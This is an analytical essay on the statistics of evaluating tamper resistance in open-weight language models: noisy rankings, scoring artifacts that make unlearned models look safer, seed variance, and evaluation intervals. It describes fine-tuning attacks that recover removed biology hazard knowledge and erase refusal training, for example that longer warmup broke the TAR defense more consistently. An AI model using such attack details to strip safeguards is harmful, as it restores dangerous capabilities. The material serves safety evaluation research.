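Seven of the ten leads are smaller than 0.02, the largest error for a drop of 0.2. If two neighboring models could each be off by that much in opposite directions, only the leads of 0.065 and 0.049 would be certain to survive. These two leads divide the list into the top eight models, two small models, and TAR. This is a worst case, since models that fall early under the same attack would tend to have errors in the same direction. Still, the order within the top eight deserves little weight.

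Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the LAT model outperforms the undefended baseline, Llama 3.1 8B. But the LAT model was built from Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, so any difference could come from the change of release. A proper reference run would apply the same attacks to plain Llama 3 8B, which isn't among the eleven models.

LAT's lead is also tiny, 0.321 against 0.316. When Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with batches of 4 instead of 8, its TRI fell from 0.314 to 0.292. That drop of 0.022 is more than four times LAT's lead, and it would put Llama 3.1 8B below the Representation Rerouting model if that model's score stayed the same.

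TamperTest describes the shift as small because the TRIs of the eleven models span more than 0.2. That is fair when comparing models at the top and bottom of the list. Phi-3, Qwen3 1.7B and the LAT model also did consistently well across all four attacks, so the choice of training text probably doesn't explain the broad pattern. But neither point makes a lead of 0.005 reliable.

The curves may be more informative than the ranking. Dahlgren and Muhamed found non-monotone changes in every model, with temporary recoveries in some. Evaluating only the endpoints would have missed all of these changes. Some may be due to chance, though, because a score near 50% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way. On the full set of 1,273 biology questions, the intervals in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* were about 2 points either way.

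### Safety scores that are too good

TAR came last because of its low capability. During the attacks, its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144, and Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR achieves safety by sacrificing the model's functionality. The paper reports TAR's TRI as 0.161 in the text and 0.145 in the table. TAR is last either way, but half of the gaps between consecutive methods in the ranking are smaller than this discrepancy.

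A safety of 0.917 means that TAR answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing on 100 questions would almost never give a score that far below 25%. TAR must have either recognized the right answers and avoided them or, much more likely, failed to give usable answers.

TamperTest runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and uses its multiple-choice scorer. In the accompanying question format, the model writes out an answer (UK AISI's *Solvers*), which the scorer marks against the correct choice (UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*). Under the general rules in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, empty replies and answers in the wrong format count as incorrect and stay in the total. If TAR guessed at random whenever it gave a valid letter, 8% accuracy would mean it gave one for only about a third of the questions.

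This is a reasonable rule for a capability test, since a garbled answer is of little use to a user. But on WMDP, where wrong answers are counted as a sign of safety, the rule makes a model score as safer when it garbles its answers.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain et al., 2025) shows how large the effect can be. It reports accuracy both by the model's written answer and by which of the letters A to D the model considered most probable, regardless of what it would write. One model tested was Zephyr after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text. Its written answers were correct on 14.3% of the WMDP biology questions, and only 36.9% were valid letters. By letter probabilities, its accuracy was 30.2%. Safety would be 0.86 using written answers and 0.70 using letter probabilities.

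On the questions where Zephyr gave no valid letter, its most probable letter was right about 25% of the time, the same as guessing, so the invalid answers hid little knowledge. Written scoring still made the model look safer than one that knew nothing about the material.

Zephyr could generally follow the format. It gave valid letters for 95% of a 100-question sample of MMLU, so its failures were concentrated in the subject that RMU had targeted. *Leak@k* (2025) reports a related effect from adding a fifth option, an apology for not knowing, to the biology questions. The original model chose this option 12.4% of the time, and the RMU version chose it 62.5% of the time. Another unlearning method, NPO, raised the figure to 94.2% and often made the model write gibberish. Failing to answer may therefore be part of how some unlearning methods work. It gives some protection against someone who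 only reads the model's replies, but an attacker with the weights can read the probabilities instead.

Using letter probabilities, Jang and colleagues scored a TAR biology model at 27.8% on WMDP and 47.4% on the MMLU sample before any attack. Its TRS at step zero would then be 0.722 × 0.474, or about 0.34, close to the TRI of the second-ranked model. This doesn't mean TAR deserves second place, because these scores are from before the attack, the MMLU sample stands in for three capability tests, and Tamirisa and colleagues also found low general accuracy after attacks that TAR resisted. But even a completely broken model would have a TRI of about 0.19 if the tester always took its most probable letter as the answer. TAR's published TRI is lower, at 0.145, so the scoring method must account for some of the deficit.

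Other models in the ranking may have the same problem. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared strict automatic scoring with a language model's judgments of the same answers for 36 ordinary models. On multiple-choice tests, strict scoring lowered the measured accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 23.3 points and that of the smallest Qwen3 by 20.8. Qwen3 4B lost 3.2 points, and the Gemma 3 models lost almost nothing. The prompt and scorer differed from TamperTest's, so these losses can't be carried over, but they show that a ranking across model families can partly reflect how neatly the models format their answers.

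The TRI of Llama 3.1 8B is slight evidence of this. Capability can't exceed 1, so a TRI of 0.316 requires an average safety of at least 0.316, or a WMDP accuracy of at most 68.4%. At a more realistic capability of 0.7, the accuracy would be about 55%. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for the undefended Llama 3 8B. Unless Llama 3.1 is much worse at biology, the attacks must have damaged the model or the scorer must have rejected many of its answers.

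Multiplying by capability doesn't necessarily correct the error. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of the biology questions and 70% of the general ones. If it always answers in the right format, its TRS is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. If it garbles a random quarter of its answers, its accuracies fall to 60% and 52.5%, and its TRS rises to 0.40 × 0.525 = 0.21. Its score is 50% higher even though it is less useful and has lost no knowledge.

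Dahlgren and Muhamed allow for a weighted version of the TRS, in which safety and capability are raised to different powers. Here, the garbled version would still score higher if capability were squared (0.110 against 0.098), but not if it were cubed. A simpler remedy is to report the share of valid answers at every test, including step zero, next to an accuracy based on letter probabilities. Readers could then recognize a sudden fall in the share of valid answers instead of mistaking it for a gain in safety.

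### Separating the starting level from the resistance

Even with perfect scoring, the TRI would mix how good the model was at the start with how much of that the attack took away. For example, a hypothetical Model A, which nobody has tried to make safe, knows a fair amount of hazardous biology, and the attack changes nothing. A hypothetical Model B has been through unlearning, which the attack steadily reverses.

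| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, start to end | 0.40 to 0.40 | 0.70 to 0.30 |
| Capability throughout | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| TRS, start to end | 0.30 to 0.30 | 0.49 to 0.21 |
| TRI | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| TRI divided by TRS(0) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Model B has the higher TRI because its high starting TRS outweighs its low final TRS, even though the attack cut its TRS by more than half and left it less safe than Model A.

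This matters for the published ranking because eight of the eleven models are like Model A. Dahlgren and Muhamed call a model tamper-resistant if it takes extensive fine-tuning to recover knowledge removed from it, and if its general abilities decline little in the process. Nobody had applied a defense of this kind to Phi-3 or Qwen3. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may rank first because of its high-quality synthetic training data. It may also have known less about hazardous biology to begin with, which its baseline would help to show. That would make Phi-3 safer, but it wouldn't show that the model resists attacks.

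Dividing the whole curve by TRS(0) makes every model start at 1, so the area measures the average fraction of the starting score that remained. In the example, Model A then scores higher, 1.00 to 0.71.

However, the division discards the starting level. A model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.20 throughout the attack would also get 1.00, even though it would be nearly useless. Model A's perfect result also means little, because there was no safeguard for the attack to remove.

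Division also magnifies errors in the baseline. Suppose the measured TRS at step zero is off by 0.03 in either direction and all later scores are right. Model B's normalized result would lie between 0.68 and 0.75. For the nearly useless model, whose true TRS is 0.15, it would range from 0.85 to 1.23. The weakest models would therefore have the least reliable results, and a result above 1 could mean either that the model improved or that its baseline was measured too low.

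For a defense that removes knowledge, there is a more meaningful way to use the baseline, which is to calculate how much of the removed knowledge the attack brought back:

share recovered = (accuracy after attack − accuracy at step zero) / (undefended accuracy − accuracy at step zero)

With Tamirisa and colleagues' biology averages, LLMU's share is (61.3 − 29.9) / (70.5 − 29.9), or 77%, and TAR's is (35.2 − 28.1) / (70.5 − 28.1), or 17%. The same calculation at each checkpoint would give a curve that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the attacker has regained everything. The calculation requires baselines for both the undefended and the defended model, and the curve needs a capability curve beside it. For Model A, the share is correctly undefined, because no knowledge was removed and the denominator is zero.

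## Repeating the same attack: how much scores vary by chance

A degradation curve usually comes from one run of one attack. If the researchers trained again with the examples in a different order, or just asked the same model the same questions again, the scores would differ somewhat. Until they know by how much, they can't tell whether a fall or recovery in the scores came from the training or from chance.

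### Five copies of the same fine-tuning run

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for harmless fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples, none about safety. They used LoRA with batches of 64, or about 229 steps per epoch. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Further runs on answers that Llama itself had written brought the total to 150 checkpoints.

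Their safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. A judge model decides whether each answer fulfills the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that do. They generated answers at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always takes the most probable next token, while at 0.7 the same request can get a different answer each time. Given the same request to write abuse about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama scolded the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

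When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. A noise estimate based only on the released model would therefore be too small for the later checkpoints.

Changing the training seed added to the variation. The largest difference was for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models much more harmful with every seed, so the choice of seed didn't affect the main conclusion. But it could have affected the comparison between temperatures. Llama's average score was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite.

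The choice of seed can even change the direction of an effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, using two seeds for 11 of the models. For three of those 11, it found a statistically significant loss of alignment with only one seed. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure version was slightly less aligned than the secure version with one seed and slightly more aligned with the other.

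### New seeds that broke two defenses

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated published attacks on TAR and on another defense, RepNoise, which trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. RepNoise's original evaluation used a fixed order of examples and always chose the most probable token, so running it again would have given the same result.

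Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates. At the two higher rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published results fell within the range of the new ones. They were accurate for one order of the examples, but an attacker could try other orders.

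The same thing happened with TAR. Before the attack, the TAR model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks for 1,000 steps each, with five seeds.

| Attack on TAR | Published result | Highest WMDP accuracy in five new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 32 | No recovery of knowledge | Over 60% |
| Batches of 64 | About 45% accuracy | Over 60% |
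| Batches of 64, 30-step warmup | No recovery of knowledge | Over 60% |

With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance variation on the test can't explain a rise of 35 points. The runs must have produced models that differed in how many questions they could answer.

The likely reason is that TAR makes the first few steps of an attack unstable. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients, which determine the size and direction of each weight update, were extremely large at the start, and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these large updates damaged the model. When they lengthened the warmup to 100 steps and let the learning rate decay afterwards, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy far more consistently. Whether TAR withstood the attack in a given run may therefore have depended on how the first few steps went.

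The training software also affected the results. Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training code with Hugging Face's widely used trainer and kept the same model, data and settings. The attack then worked about as well against RepNoise as it did on the undefended model, and results varied less between runs. One difference was that the new code trained the model only on the answers, while the original code also trained it to predict the prompt and the padding, the filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long.

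They also found that TAR's code could replace the shuffled order with a fixed one, or ignore the user's seed. Runs labeled with different seeds could then train on the same examples in the same order. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged three seeds per attack. If this problem affected those runs, the average contained less independent evidence than it seemed to. Comparing the first few batches across seeds would reveal the problem.

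Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because a defender can't choose the attacker's seed. This is the right number for judging a defense. For a degradation curve, it is better to plot every run, because taking the worst score at each step could combine scores from different runs into a curve that no single run produced.

### Three sources of variation

A score can vary because of the choice of questions, the sampling and judging of the responses, or the training run that produced the model.

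*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Another sample might be easier or harder, so the choice of questions adds error to the score. Adding new questions reduces this error, but repeating the same ones doesn't.

A model's responses can vary even when the questions stay the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four chat models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. Even at temperature 0, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes these changes partly to rounding on graphics processors and partly to the judge, which alone accounted for at least nine of one model's 81 changes.

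Repeated responses and more questions both average out this randomness. Neither corrects for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Larsen's two judges agreed on only 89.1% of the answers that both labeled.

Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to remove the noise, and Miller advises against changing it for this purpose. A model that complies with a request 40% of the time at temperature 1 may refuse it every time at temperature 0. The result is then more repeatable, but it hides the risk at the higher setting.

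A training seed can shift the answers to many questions at once, so a thousand questions would measure one fine-tuned model precisely but wouldn't show how another run would turn out. Only training with more seeds can show that. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a method for safety training, resampled answers from fixed models five times because retraining every model was too expensive, and noted that this was no substitute for training with several seeds.

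| Source of variation | More questions | Repeated responses | More training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Reduce it | No effect | No effect if the questions stay the same |
| Response noise | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it, because each model gives new responses |
| Training run | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |

A simple model shows how the sources combine. Suppose that researchers ask n questions, take K responses to each, and repeat the training with S seeds. The variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is roughly

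variance = Q/n + R/(nKS) + T/S

where Q measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, R is the response noise on a typical question, and T is the variance between training runs. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which gives Q = 1/12 and R = 1/6. Suppose also that the runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, so T = 0.0016. Five such runs would typically span about 9 points, like the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues found.

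| Questions | Responses per question | Training seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 3.4 points |

The last three rows all require 1,000 responses, but ten seeds also require ten training runs. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 for each run on Alpaca with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and $37.95 for each run on Dolly. They compared seeds only on Alpaca.

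### What 100 questions can show

For a test with right or wrong answers, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. This includes variation from the choice of questions and from randomness in the model's responses, but not variation between training runs.

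If two checkpoints answer different sets of 100 questions and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, to pass the usual 95% test, so an apparent fall in accuracy from 55% to 45% would not pass.

Using the same questions at both checkpoints allows a more sensitive test, because a hard question is usually hard for both. This paired test uses only the answers that changed. Suppose that 10 of the 100 answers change from wrong to right between two checkpoints and four change from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 6 points. If b answers change one way and c the other,

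standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is √(14 − 0.36)/100, or about 3.7 points. The rise is only 1.6 standard errors, so it isn't significant. Tossing a coin 14 times gives a similar answer. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 happens about 18% of the time.

The paired test is most precise when few answers change. If 23 answers improved and 17 got worse, the rise would still be 6 points, but the standard error would be 6.3. Researchers therefore need to save the individual answers, because they can't tell from the two totals how many changed.

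With all 1,273 biology questions and the same proportions of changed answers, the standard error would drop from 3.7 points to about 1.0, and a 6-point rise would be very convincing. These calculations assume independent questions. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the true standard error can be much larger. Miller found it was about three times as large on one reading test.

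A smooth curve doesn't show that the scores are precise. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that testing every checkpoint on the same questions shows the noise in the model's responses but hides the error from the choice of questions. A model that always gave the same answers would produce a flat line between two tests, even if the 100 questions were unusually easy.

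### Testing the recoveries in TamperTest

Dahlgren and Muhamed plotted TamperTest's reversals and temporary recoveries without error bars or repeated seeds, and did not report the sizes of the recoveries.

Reversals alone are weak evidence. If a model's true score never changed and six tests had independent errors, the six scores would fall steadily only once in 720 attempts, so nearly every flat curve would appear to reverse. A real decline produces fewer reversals, but if the true score fell by 2 points per interval and the standard error of each change were 3.7 points, the measured score would still rise in about three intervals out of ten.

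The size of a recovery matters more. A capability score is less noisy than a safety score because it averages 300 questions instead of 100. Some of the curves also average the four attacks, which reduces the response noise but not the error from the choice of questions, since all four attacks use the same ones. If 14% of answers change between tests, as in the example above, the thresholds are roughly as follows.

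| Curve | Change needed to pass a 95% test |
|---|---|
| Safety, one attack | 7 points |
| Safety, average of four attacks | 4 to 7 points |
| Capability, one attack | 4 points |
| Capability, average of four attacks | 2 to 4 points |

The lower figures for the averages apply if the errors in the four attacks are independent, and the higher figures apply if the errors are identical. All the thresholds rise if fine-tuning changes more of the answers.

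Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Eleven models, four attacks, five intervals and two curves give 440 changes between neighboring tests. If no model had truly changed, about 22 of these would still look significant at the 95% level by chance, and about 11 of those would be rises. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for multiple comparisons as well as using paired comparisons. The simplest correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. For the five intervals of one curve, this would raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6.

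Some of the recoveries may well be real, but a 6-point rise on one safety curve would not be good evidence of one. If the checkpoints still exist, the researchers could test the two on either side of a recovery with all 1,273 biology questions to find out whether those two models differ. To find out whether the attack usually causes a recovery, they would have to repeat it with other seeds and see whether the score recovers at about the same step.

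### An error at step zero affects every change

Every change measured from the baseline includes the baseline's error. Suppose a model's true safety is 0.60 throughout an attack, but the step-zero test happens to give 0.65. The next five tests give 0.59, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58. Every checkpoint appears to have lost safety, by 5 points on average, because the step-zero score was too high by chance. The five drops share that error, so they are not independent evidence of damage.

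Adding checkpoints doesn't remove the error in the baseline. If each score has an independent error of 5 points, the difference between the baseline and the average of five checkpoints whose true score hasn't changed has a standard error of about 5.5 points. With a hundred checkpoints it would still be slightly above 5. However, the baseline error doesn't affect comparisons between later checkpoints, such as the size of a fall between steps 100 and 200.

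The baseline should therefore have more repeated responses than any single later checkpoint. If response noise is the main problem, the most efficient way to compare m later checkpoints with step zero is to collect about √m times as many responses at step zero as at each later checkpoint. With 20 later checkpoints, that is four or five responses per question at step zero for every one at a later checkpoint. At temperature 0, repeated responses are nearly identical, so it is better to add questions and use the full set at every checkpoint.

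Researchers can also test the released model twice and treat the second test as if it came from an attacked checkpoint. Because no training took place between the tests, any difference is noise or an error in the setup. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind. It also cites Messing (2026), which found that the usual standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, a good reason to measure the noise directly.

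### The highest of many checkpoints is too high

An attacker wants the most harmful checkpoint, so researchers often report the highest harmfulness score on the curve. That score probably overstates the checkpoint's true harmfulness, because choosing the highest score favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. If 21 checkpoints are equally harmful and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value on average. With a standard error of 5 points and a true harmfulness of 50%, the highest score would be around 59%.

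The size of this error depends on the evaluation schedule. For six equal checkpoints the expected excess is about 1.3 standard errors, and for 51 it is about 2.3. A researcher who switched from six tests to 51 could therefore see the peak rise by 5 points without any change in the model. Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the problem, because a set that is too easy or too hard shifts all the scores together.

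Papers can still report the worst case, because some checkpoints and seeds really are more harmful than others. Only the part of the peak score that comes from measurement error is false.

Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions separates its ability from the luck that helped it get chosen. New responses to the old questions would remove only the response noise, because the checkpoint may have scored highest partly because those questions happened to suit it. For an attack on biology knowledge, a tester could search for the peak with 100 WMDP questions and retest it on the other 1,173, which would give the retest score a standard error of about 1.5 points. That score is a fair estimate for the chosen checkpoint, but it may fall below the true peak if the noisy search picked the wrong one. Retesting the top three or four checkpoints makes that less likely, though the highest of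 those retest scores will again be slightly too high.

Averaging neighboring checkpoints also reduces the noise. When Wang compared two training runs on a programming benchmark, averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. This works well for a difference that lasts across checkpoints, but it would shrink a peak that appears at only one.

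## The stability gap: an experiment that varied the evaluation interval

Noise in a test can look like a fall in safety, and a long evaluation interval can miss a real one. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, measured how much a long interval can miss. They worked with image classifiers, not language models, and compared tests every 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps.

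### A drop between the usual tests

The classifiers learned several tasks in sequence. In Split-MNIST, the first task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the second added twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. Split-CIFAR10 divided ten kinds of animals and vehicles into five tasks in the same way, and Split-MiniImagenet divided 100 classes into 20 tasks. Mini-DomainNet kept the same 126 classes in every task but changed the image style, for example from clip art to paintings.

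A network that trains only on the newest task soon forgets the earlier ones. A standard remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Researchers usually tested a network only at the end of each task, and at those points replay seemed to work fairly well. De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step, using replay with half of each batch drawn from stored examples. They found that accuracy on the old tasks dropped sharply as soon as a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

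They attribute the drop to the sizes of the gradients. At the start of a new task, the network already classifies the replayed images well, so those images produce almost no gradient. The new images produce a large one, so the first updates improve performance on the new task and worsen it on the old ones. Once the network starts to misclassify the replayed images, their gradient grows and the network relearns them. A larger memory doesn't prevent the drop, which Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, saw even when they kept training on all the old data. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), the drop also occurs when every task comes from the same distribution.

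De Lange and colleagues introduced two measures that respond to temporary drops. *Minimum accuracy* takes the lowest accuracy recorded on each old task since the network learned it, then averages these over the old tasks. *Windowed forgetting* looks at w consecutive tests at a time and finds the largest fall:

windowed forgetting = largest value of A(m) − A(n)

where A is the accuracy on a task, test m comes before test n, and both lie within the same w tests. The result is again an average over tasks. Suppose that five tests of one task give 95%, 93%, 60%, 72% and 90%. The minimum accuracy is 60%. Windowed forgetting is 35 points for a window of five tests and 33 points for a window of two. The first and last tests alone show a loss of 5 points.

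### The same training at four intervals

The table shows the minimum accuracy with replay, averaged over five seeds. Each test used 1,000 images per task.

| Benchmark | Every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 73.0% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Split-MiniImagenet | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
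| Mini-DomainNet | 9.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

On Split-MNIST, testing every 100 steps overstated the minimum by 18 points. Testing every 1,000 steps gave the same result, probably because the lowest scores on both schedules came from tests at the ends of tasks. Each task lasted about 500 steps, so the network must have recovered from most of the drop within the first 100. Testing every 10 steps captured about three quarters of the drop.

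The Split-CIFAR10 averages look similar at every interval, despite a serious error in the measurements behind them. Testing every 100 steps missed a fall to zero on the fourth task in two of the five seeds. If all the other minimums were zero, an average of 2.0% over five seeds means that those two runs had minimums of about 5% each. Each of these is itself an average over four old tasks, so the lowest accuracy recorded for the fourth task would have been around 20% in both runs, instead of the true value of zero.

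Testing every 1,000 steps gave a lower minimum than testing every 100. Adding tests to a single run cannot raise its minimum, so the two schedules must have differed in some other way, such as the runs, the exact steps tested or the sample of images. With so few tests per task, the measured minimum depends heavily on which steps are tested.

Windowed forgetting is harder to compare across intervals because its window is defined in tests instead of steps. Ten consecutive tests span 9 steps at an interval of 1 and 90 steps at an interval of 10. On Split-MiniImagenet, ten-test forgetting rose from 56.6 to 60.9 points when the interval went from 1 to 10, even though testing every 10 steps recorded less of each drop. Researchers who compare schedules should define the window in steps.

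Testing only at the end can also hide differences between training sets. In another experiment, each new task showed the digits rotated further than the last. Raising the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task lowered the final average accuracy by only 6.6 points but lowered the minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

### Small tests exaggerate the drop

Using fewer examples in each test reduces the compute needed for frequent testing, but using too few overstates forgetting, whereas testing too rarely understates it. On Split-MNIST with tests at every step, using 100 images instead of 1,000 raised the measured forgetting over 100 steps from 21.2 to 27.8 points and lowered the measured minimum accuracy from 73.0% to 69.4%. The full test sets gave 20.8 points and 72.3%, so 1,000 images were enough.

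Windowed forgetting subtracts a low score from an earlier high one, so noise inflates it, just as noise inflates the highest score among many checkpoints. De Lange and colleagues also drew a new random sample of images for every test, which added more noise.

Testing 100 images at every step takes as much computation as testing 1,000 images every 10 steps. The full test at every step gave a minimum of 72.3%. The first plan's minimum was 2.9 points too low, and the second's was 5.1 points too high. The results varied by several points between seeds, so this comparison can't settle which plan is better. But two laboratories that use the same amount of computation for testing could report quite different drops for the same model.

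### The chance of catching a drop

Suppose that a drop lasts w steps and that tests come every Δ steps. If the drop is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, it has Δ possible positions relative to the schedule. When w is smaller than Δ, exactly w of these positions put a test inside the drop. When w is at least Δ, all of them do. The chance of catching the drop is therefore

chance = min(1, w/Δ)

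If a drop lasts 20 steps and evaluations are 100 steps apart, the chance that an evaluation falls within the drop is 20/100, or 20%. The table shows how much more evaluation is needed to raise that chance in a 500-step attack.

| Interval | Number of tests | Chance of catching a 20-step drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 20% |
| 50 | 11 | 40% |
| 25 | 21 | 80% |
| 20 | 26 | 100% |
| 10 | 51 | 100%, with two tests inside the drop |

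The formula is correct only if any test during the drop would reveal it. A small fall may not be statistically significant, so w should include only the steps at which the fall is large enough to detect. If safety falls by 30 points and recovers in a V shape, all within 20 steps, it is more than 15 points down for only about 10 of them. A tester who can detect only falls of at least 15 points has a 10% chance of finding this one with tests every 100 steps.

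The assumption of random timing matters more. If the drop came at an independent random time in each run, five seeds would give a 67% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). But the stability gap always follows the switch to new data, which happens at step zero in an attack. If the drop lasts from step 5 to step 24 in every run, tests at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on will miss it with any number of seeds.

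Shifting the schedule from one seed to the next solves this with almost no extra work. After the baseline, researchers could test the first seed at steps 20, 120, 220 and so on, the second at steps 40, 140 and 240, and the fifth at steps 100, 200 and 300. Together, the five runs would have a test every 20 steps. If a 20-step drop occurs at the same point in every run, one run will show it, but only one, so the researchers would need to retest nearby checkpoints from the other runs to confirm it.

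### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

Sparse tests can also produce a false pattern. A fast cycle sampled too rarely looks like a slow one, which engineers call aliasing. For example, a spoked wheel in a film sometimes seems to turn slowly backwards because the camera takes too few pictures per turn.

A hypothetical safety score swings smoothly between 0.9 and 0.5 in a 90-step cycle, with no long-term trend. If it is tested every 100 steps, each test falls 10 steps later in the cycle than the one before. Starting from a peak, the six scores from step 0 to step 500 are 0.90, 0.85, 0.73, 0.60, 0.51 and 0.51. A reader would see a safeguard that wears away over 400 steps, although the score first reached its lowest point at step 45 and returned to its starting value at step 90. Real safety curves are unlikely to be this regular, but the example shows that a smooth plot is no evidence that the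 interval was short enough.

The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem rules this out when samples are close enough together. If a signal contains no frequency higher than B, samples spaced less than 1/(2B) apart determine it completely, which means more than two samples per cycle of the fastest component. The fastest cycle in the example takes 90 steps, so the evaluation interval would have to be shorter than 45 steps.

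This theorem doesn't provide a safe evaluation interval for an attack. It requires a known upper limit on the curve's frequencies, and a curve with a sudden jump has no such limit, because forming a sharp edge from smooth waves requires waves of ever higher frequency. The limit also can't be worked out from the test scores, since any six scores are compatible with both a gentle curve and one that collapses and recovers between two tests. Finally, the theorem assumes exact samples, while safety scores contain noise.

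During training, the weights change only once per step, so testing after every step misses no changes. Any longer interval relies on an assumption about how fast the model can change, and researchers can check that assumption only by testing more often, at least in a trial run.

### Patterns that repeat every epoch

Many fine-tuning studies, including those by Vishnubhotla and colleagues and by Fraser and colleagues, test at the end of each epoch. If a score rises and falls once per epoch, these tests always measure it at the same point in the cycle, so the curve looks flat.

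In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found such a cycle in language models. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model for five epochs of 1,000 steps each. Every epoch used the same 100 news articles in the same order, with ten steps per article. The model's loss on the first article fell while it trained on that article and rose again as it moved on to others. In the second epoch, this loss peaked at around the 60th article and then started to fall, although the model didn't see the first article again until the third epoch. By then, it had recovered from more than half of the forgetting. Measuring the loss only at the end of each epoch would have missed the peak every time.

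When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other articles in each epoch, the early recovery disappeared, and the loss kept rising until the first article returned. But shuffling doesn't remove every cycle. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) describes swings in the training loss within each epoch that come from reshuffling the data combined with momentum, in which the optimizer carries part of earlier updates forward.

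Measurements of an attack could have a similar problem if its dataset mixed harmful and harmless examples in a fixed order. If the harmless ones came last, a test at the end of each epoch would always measure the model just after it had trained on harmless examples. An interval that doesn't divide evenly into the epoch is better. With epochs of 1,000 steps, testing every 130 steps reaches different points in the cycle from one epoch to the next.

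### How far this applies to attacks on language models

Replay helps the classifiers recover because every batch contains old examples. A typical attack trains only on the attacker's data, so the training objective does not reward the model for refusing again. The closest experiment by De Lange and colleagues is training without replay. On Split-MNIST, accuracy on the old tasks dropped by an average of 86 points within ten steps, and it fell to zero and stayed near it.

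Safety training can disappear in the same way. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it a new, fully obedient identity. Its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, and returned to about 99% only after training on ten refusals. In a separate experiment with invented biographies, accuracy on an old question-answering task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of a new task, then rose slowly to about 20%. Retraining on half of the old questions restored nearly all the answers to the other half, which showed that the model still had the knowledge.

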